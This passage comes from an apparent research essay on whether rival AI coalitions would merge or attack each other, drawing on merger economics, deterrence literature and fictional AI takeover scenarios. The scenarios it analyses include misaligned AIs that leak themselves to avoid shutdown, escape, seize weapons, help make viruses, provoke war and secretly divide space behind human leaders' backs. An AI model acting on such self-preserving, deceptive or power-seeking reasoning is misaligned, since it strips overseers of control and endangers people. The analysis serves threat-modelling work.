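Now suppose investors are sure that two of the three will merge but don't know which. Each firm has a two-thirds chance of earning 9 and a one-third chance of earning 6, so its shares reflect average earnings of 8. When two firms announce a merger, each one's value rises from 8 to 9 because shareholders learn that it won't be the one left out, even though its profit falls from 10 to 9.

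AI coalitions could face the same pressure. With three coalitions, two might merge on terms neither likes because each fears the other will merge with the third instead. They would merge early even if nobody's relative power was changing. The race might also leave them less time than they would like to check the successor.

Gary Gorton, Matthias Kahl and Richard Rosen reached a related conclusion in *Eat or Be Eaten* (2009). In their theory, managers enjoy running an independent firm and expect that a change in technology or regulation will soon make takeovers profitable. A firm can buy only a smaller one, so a manager can avoid being taken over by buying another firm first, even if the purchase loses money for shareholders.

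Suppose three firms have sizes 5, 4 and 3. The largest could buy the second, but not if the second has already bought the smallest and grown to 7. The largest can foresee this and may buy the smallest itself. Both have a reason to act before takeovers become profitable, and the smallest firm becomes valuable mainly for what it adds to a larger one. Firms may also merge for the opposite reason, to attract a buyer who will pay a high price.

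The evidence for these theories is suggestive. Fridolfsson and Stennek's model can explain why profits fall while share prices rise, but so can other explanations, such as investors expecting too much from mergers. If being left out usually hurt a firm, its shares should fall when two of its rivals announce a merger. Studies of American mergers have often found that rivals' shares rise instead, perhaps because the merger lets all firms in the industry charge more or because investors think the rivals will be taken over next. Pre-emption may therefore explain some mergers without being typical. Gorton and colleagues predict that the sizes of the firms in an industry determine who buys whom and whether the purchase is profitable, and they report that data on acquisitions support this. Their result concerns managers who value control, which shareholders may not.

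The merger of the internet company AOL and the media company Time Warner shows how an early deal can lock in a temporary advantage. The companies announced it in January 2000, when internet shares were close to their peak. AOL's shareholders were to receive 55 percent of the combined company, although Time Warner had several times AOL's revenue. AOL's share price fell by about a third during the year the merger took to complete, but its shareholders still received 55 percent. AOL benefited from agreeing early whether or not it expected the fall. The exchange of shares served much the same purpose as the weights in a merger of AI coalitions.

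AOL's position survived that year because the two companies had signed a contract that courts would enforce. Twitter had the same protection in 2022, when Elon Musk agreed in April to buy it for about $44 billion and tried to withdraw in July, after technology shares had fallen. Twitter sued, and Musk completed the purchase in October at the original price, shortly before the trial was due to begin. In the compute example, a rising side that could get better terms after six months would not face such a lawsuit.

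Courts also deter firms from attacking each other, the option that makes the choice so dangerous for AI coalitions. A firm that expects to decline can cut prices, sue or look for another partner, but it cannot lawfully destroy its rival's factories. Both firms' shareholders usually want money, so they do not have to build a new owner with mixed goals and inspect it for hidden loyalty. Company mergers are therefore evidence that fear of a worse position later can lead to an early merger when the law makes the deal binding. They do not show whether two rivals would wait for a slow merger to finish when either could attack instead.

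## Written scenarios and strategic forecasts

Several writers have imagined AIs that must complete a slow merger while any of them could still attack. Others have tried to forecast whether states would attack one another's AI projects. The author of an invented story has to say what each side does next and why, so readers can check each step of the reasoning, but the story is not evidence of how likely anything is.

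### Two weakening AIs force a deal

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* takes place in 2027. An American company, OpenBrain, has built Agent-4, an AI with long-term goals that conflict with those of its makers. Agent-4 expects them to find out and shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. At the Chinese company DeepCent, the copy meets Deep-1, which is also misaligned, and the two agree to work together.

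The Americans shut Agent-4 down, but copies escape from DeepCent, and Agent-4 then publishes itself online. More than a dozen governments start using it. Through them it gains control of drones and missiles, and it helps terrorist groups make dangerous viruses. Deep-2, an improved version of Deep-1, gains control over much of China's military technology. Meanwhile, the American government moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to a rival company, Elaris Labs, whose AI, Elara-3, is aligned with human interests.

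Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at 10 percent. They could wait and gather more resources, but the Americans have far more compute and would soon make Elara-3 much stronger than either of them, so they decide to escalate the crisis immediately. In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. The two AIs conclude that they probably cannot provoke a war large enough to let them take over, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. Deep-2 would get 50 percent of space, Agent-4 would get 25 percent, and Elara-3 would get Earth and the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies.

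The three AIs then design a successor, Consensus-1, which is publicly meant to enforce an arms control treaty but also has the secret task of carrying out the division of space. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making new chips that can run only Consensus-1 will take nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI compute. They also cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can use those chips to train a stronger AI.

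### Which steps fit the theory

Agent-4 and Deep-2 are losing relative power, and their reason for acting in December is preventive. Their threat is believable because they expect to end up with almost nothing if they don't act, so even a 10 percent chance of winning everything is worth taking. The scenario describes them as less risk-averse than people because they would accept the risk of destruction for control of whole galaxies.

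The order of events fits less well, because two AIs that could get three-quarters of space by bargaining had little reason to try to start a world war first. Perhaps they needed the crisis to prove how much harm they could do. One reason Elara-3 does give for advising the White House to negotiate is that these opponents, unlike human leaders, don't fear retaliation.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 form an alliance, although the scenario compares their partnership to a corporate merger. They keep separate goals and later receive separate shares. According to the author's commentary, each would do best to cooperate until it could seize power alone, and they stay together only because neither can. A real merger takes place between two companies when NeuroMorph, a third American developer, joins Elaris as OpenBrain pulls ahead. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40 percent of the combined firm. Skaperdas's model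 predicts similar alliances of weaker players against the strongest.

### Why the aligned AI gives up so much

A 10 percent chance of winning would normally justify only a small share. If the American side valued every part of space equally, it would accept a quarter only if the harm it would suffer from war were equivalent to losing at least 65 percent of the stake. In the scenario, it accepts because Elara-3 is strongly averse to the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, would rather have a smaller share for certain than risk losing everything.

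An example with invented numbers shows how much the second reason can explain. Suppose people would get 80 percent of their satisfaction from a safe Earth and 20 percent from owning all of space, and a quarter of space would give them half of that 20 percent. The deal is then worth 90 percent of the best possible outcome. A war with a 90 percent chance of victory is worth the same before counting deaths, so even slight losses in the war make the deal better.

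This shows why Elara-3 could accept giving up a quarter, but not why it had to give up that much. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have gained from any share above 10 percent, and the Americans had narrowly regained the lead. If Elara-3 had offered 15 percent and refused to go higher, the other two would have had to accept it or fight a war they would probably lose. In the scenario, the weaker side instead gets nearly all of the savings from peace. That outcome is possible, because an opponent that knows how much its rival dislikes war can demand more. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, comments that the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or that a third world war might have followed.

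### The year before the successor is ready

A year is longer than the seven months a merger could take in the compute example. The shutdown makes the longer wait possible by stopping the rising side from growing. The Americans lose the most from the shutdown, because their extra compute was why they were about to pull ahead.

Hidden compute could undermine the pause. Intelligence agencies hope to keep it below 5 percent of the world's total, but only about 10 percent is still running openly. Hidden chips could therefore provide half as much compute as those running openly, and they might be the only ones still connected well enough to train a new system. Agent-4 and Deep-2 also stay ready to attack if the deal fails, so the Americans have to watch for new biological weapons as well as hidden data centres.

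In the scenario, the treaty holds and Consensus-1 is running on most AI chips by the end of 2028. The author thinks the treaty could plausibly have broken down, and chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to model. The story therefore gives a declining side no reason to expect that coalitions would get through such a year without fighting.

The author also assumes that the three AIs can agree on a successor and make it do what they intend. The story explains the delay in chipmaking in some detail, but it says little about how each AI checks that the other two have hidden nothing in Consensus-1. Even at the end, the AIs are only fairly certain that Consensus-1 will keep the bargain. Most of the human leaders who sign the treaty do not know about the division of space.

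### The deals in AI 2027

The idea of Consensus-1 comes from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They first finished an ending in which the race continues, then added a more hopeful one in which the leading American company slows down to make its AI safe. Rival AIs make a deal in both endings.

| Scenario | Who bargains | What the weaker side gets | What happens to people |
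| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI 2027, race ending | A misaligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one | A share in the goals of a joint successor | The successor kills almost everyone |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | An aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one | Some resources in distant space | They survive and settle space |
| 2026 scenario | An aligned American AI and two misaligned ones | Three-quarters of space | They survive and keep a quarter of space |

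The race ending is the closest to a merger in Dai's sense, because the successor pursues a mixture of both AIs' goals. It also shows that a merger can prevent a war between AIs and still be a disaster for people if neither side cares about them. In the slowdown ending, the Chinese AI betrays its government in return for a much smaller share than the misaligned AIs get in the 2026 scenario. The difference may reflect how much harm Agent-4 and Deep-2 could do by the time they made their offer.

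The similar endings are not independent evidence that rival AIs would settle this way. The 2026 scenario's author wrote it with Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on AI 2027, and was surprised by how similar the result was to the slowdown ending. One earlier draft left out Consensus-1 and another had it uphold the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. The author was unsure whether this reflected something about the world or only a lack of imagination.

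### Whether such unequal AIs would bargain

The forum writer Gatlen doubts the deal in the race ending. A few months' lead could make the American AI, Agent-5, far more capable than DeepCent's, so DeepCent's AI could not tell whether Agent-5 was cheating when they built the successor. DeepCent's AI would want a larger share to make up for that risk, perhaps more than Agent-5 would give. Extracting each AI's values from its network could also take too long. Gatlen guesses there is a 90 percent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to copy its values into a successor with 99 percent accuracy.

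Gatlen allows that the weaker AI has some bargaining power. It might persuade China to bomb American data centres, or convince the world to shut both systems down. In Gatlen's example, a fight has a 50 percent chance of destroying both AIs, a 40 percent chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10 percent chance of leaving DeepCent's AI in control. Both would do better than by fighting if they made any deal that gave DeepCent's AI between 10 and 60 percent.

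With these numbers, the difficulty of checking the successor is a weaker objection than it seems. If the deal gives DeepCent's AI 20 percent, the AI expects to do better by accepting than by fighting, as long as it sees less than a 50 percent chance that the successor will secretly give it nothing. A weak side can accept a lot of doubt because it has little to lose. The time a merger takes is a stronger objection. If blending two sets of values takes years, the stronger AI may be able to disable the weaker one before they finish.

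Gatlen suggests that the two AIs might prefer a lottery that deletes DeepCent's AI with 80 percent probability and Agent-5 with 20 percent. This would avoid the risk of destroying both and the need to combine their values. But the lottery has its own commitment problem, because the AIs would need a way to delete the loser that neither could use to delete the other first, and no stronger third party exists to run it.

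### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Strategists who write about states have mostly asked how to prevent attacks on AI projects, but one proposal relies on threatening such attacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states should threaten one another with preventive sabotage, ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, to deter bids for AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, rivals would want to make such a threat because a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, and could then use it against them, or lose control of it, which would endanger everyone.

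The second danger applies to AI coalitions too. If a coalition trained a new system that turned out to have goals of its own, its rival would face another opponent. The rival could have a reason to sabotage the training even if the balance of power between the two coalitions was stable.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, argues that threats to attack a rival's AI projects are not believable. In its account, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could also prevent the strike. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and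 Khoja, 2025) replies that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage, so the impulse to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone adopts deterrence as a doctrine.

Both sides have a point, since a state can be tempted to attack without having a reliable way to deter its rival. AI coalitions with superhuman hacking skills might reach more targets than states can, which would weaken RAND's first objection. The lack of a clear threshold would still be a problem. A coalition preparing for a merger could reduce this problem by naming specific breaches, such as connecting chips that both coalitions had agreed to keep apart, but it could not easily set a threshold for a secret discovery.

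Data centres have already become targets in war. Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline months after attacks during the Iran war, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked an Amazon data centre in Bahrain in July 2026 in response to American strikes on a nuclear power plant construction site, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026). The Guard's stated motive was retaliation, whereas Iran's government in the 2026 scenario wants to slow American AI development.

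### How likely states are to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three ways in which AGI might lead to a preventive war and judged the probability low in absolute terms. Their paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is RAND's main study of the question. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Both find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

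This fits the strike condition, because a state whose monopoly is about to end is strong but declining. It is also consistent with the finding in *Unfair fights* that preventive conflict is more likely between very unequal rivals.

In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the study's four main variables: the nature of the expected power shift, how well different preventive strategies would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable (Clark, 2025). The first three correspond closely to Δ, λ and c_D. The fourth covers later demands as well as later wars, so it includes the fear of worse terms that drives Fearon's model. The strike condition also depends on how much the rising side can offer its rival to wait.

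The low estimate for states may not apply to AI coalitions. RAND's researchers think an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit to whoever gets it first. Many human leaders may doubt this, but coalitions that had themselves grown explosively would be less likely to doubt it.

### Whether a decisive advantage is possible

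In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), written for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Alex Weisiger argues that leaders would be right to doubt it, because opponents in war learn to be unpredictable and even a perfect intelligence would often lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come, and it could have ended with the German army encircled. An AI might have found the best gamble available, but that gamble could still have failed. Faster decisions would help on the battlefield until the enemy found a response, as both sides in Ukraine have repeatedly done with drones.

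Weisiger also thinks that a state with AGI could not safely disarm a nuclear power, because nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and even one that got through could do intolerable damage. Preventive war should therefore be unlikely unless leaders believe exaggerated claims about AI.

Fearon reaches a similar view of nuclear weapons in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An attacker could never fully test a plan to destroy another country's nuclear forces, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep critical systems off computer networks. Even a state with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. In the theory's terms, the weaker state could still protect what matters most to it after a large power shift, so it would have less reason to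 fight early.

AI coalitions would not automatically have this protection. A coalition that depended on a few large data centres might lose everything in a single attack, and without nuclear weapons or some equivalent it might be unable to punish the attacker. A coalition embedded in a nuclear-armed state, as Deep-2 is in China, could benefit from that state's weapons as long as the government was willing to protect it. Weisiger also finds reassurance in the fact that conquered populations resist foreign rule, but this would help a coalition only if the coalition depended on people whom the winner also needed.

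Even if a decisive advantage is impossible, fear of one could lead to an attack. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest risk is a long period in which nobody knows how close rivals are, so a faster and more open race might be safer. But Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Openness would help AI coalitions that hope to merge whichever view is right, but speed would leave them less time to complete the merger.

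Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack into three kinds: making it likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more attractive. Threats of retaliation work poorly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. RAND's researchers often favour making attacks likely to fail. Clark quotes their recommendation to build dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the whole AI industry more resilient. Dispersal has a drawback for coalitions, because it makes hardware harder to count before a merger.

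### Promising restraint

Making peace more attractive is difficult when the declining side fears what its rival will do later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states ("trampling"). One obstacle, the power shift problem, is that overwhelming power would let a country ignore penalties that restrain it today. The other, the type shift problem, is that a country's intentions may change, because new leaders take over or because power changes the existing ones.

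The rising side cannot solve the first problem by making a large sacrifice now to show good intentions, because a dishonest side would make any sacrifice that a sincere one would. In the compute example, a war today is worth 30 percent to the rising side. Avoiding the war gains it 10 points if it sincerely means to honour a 60–40 split, but could gain it 70 if it secretly means to take everything later.

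A better method is to place valuable assets in escrow, to be forfeited if the promise is broken. But the gains from breaking a promise about the long-run future could exceed any deposit. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are uncertain. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to trample others. The rival may also expect any advantage to be temporary.

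The compute example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the future stake is very large, the two sides would split the savings from peace evenly, and the declining side expects 60 percent if its position holds but nothing if its rival tramples it. If it thinks each of the three conditions independently has a 70 percent chance of being true, its risk of being trampled is about 34 percent. Waiting is then worth 39 percent, so it fights now for 50 percent. If its rival can lower the last of the three chances to 30 percent, the risk falls to about 15 percent. Waiting is then worth 51 percent, and the declining side holds back.

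Patell and Guest's strongest option is a foreclosure guarantee, which makes trampling impossible. For example, American AIs might lack the necessary abilities or refuse to use them even on their operators' orders. Developers cannot yet make AIs refuse reliably, and other countries would struggle to verify that no secret system existed. Even a safe AI might help invent something that people could use for conquest.

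A completed merger would be a foreclosure guarantee between coalitions. It could deal with both of Patell and Guest's obstacles, because neither side would keep separate power or separate intentions that might change. But the merged agent would probably build more capable successors, and each would have to preserve the agreed weights. Patell and Guest expect this to be harder than making a single system behave as intended. They also warn that a system whose goals nobody can change would be dangerous if those goals were wrong.
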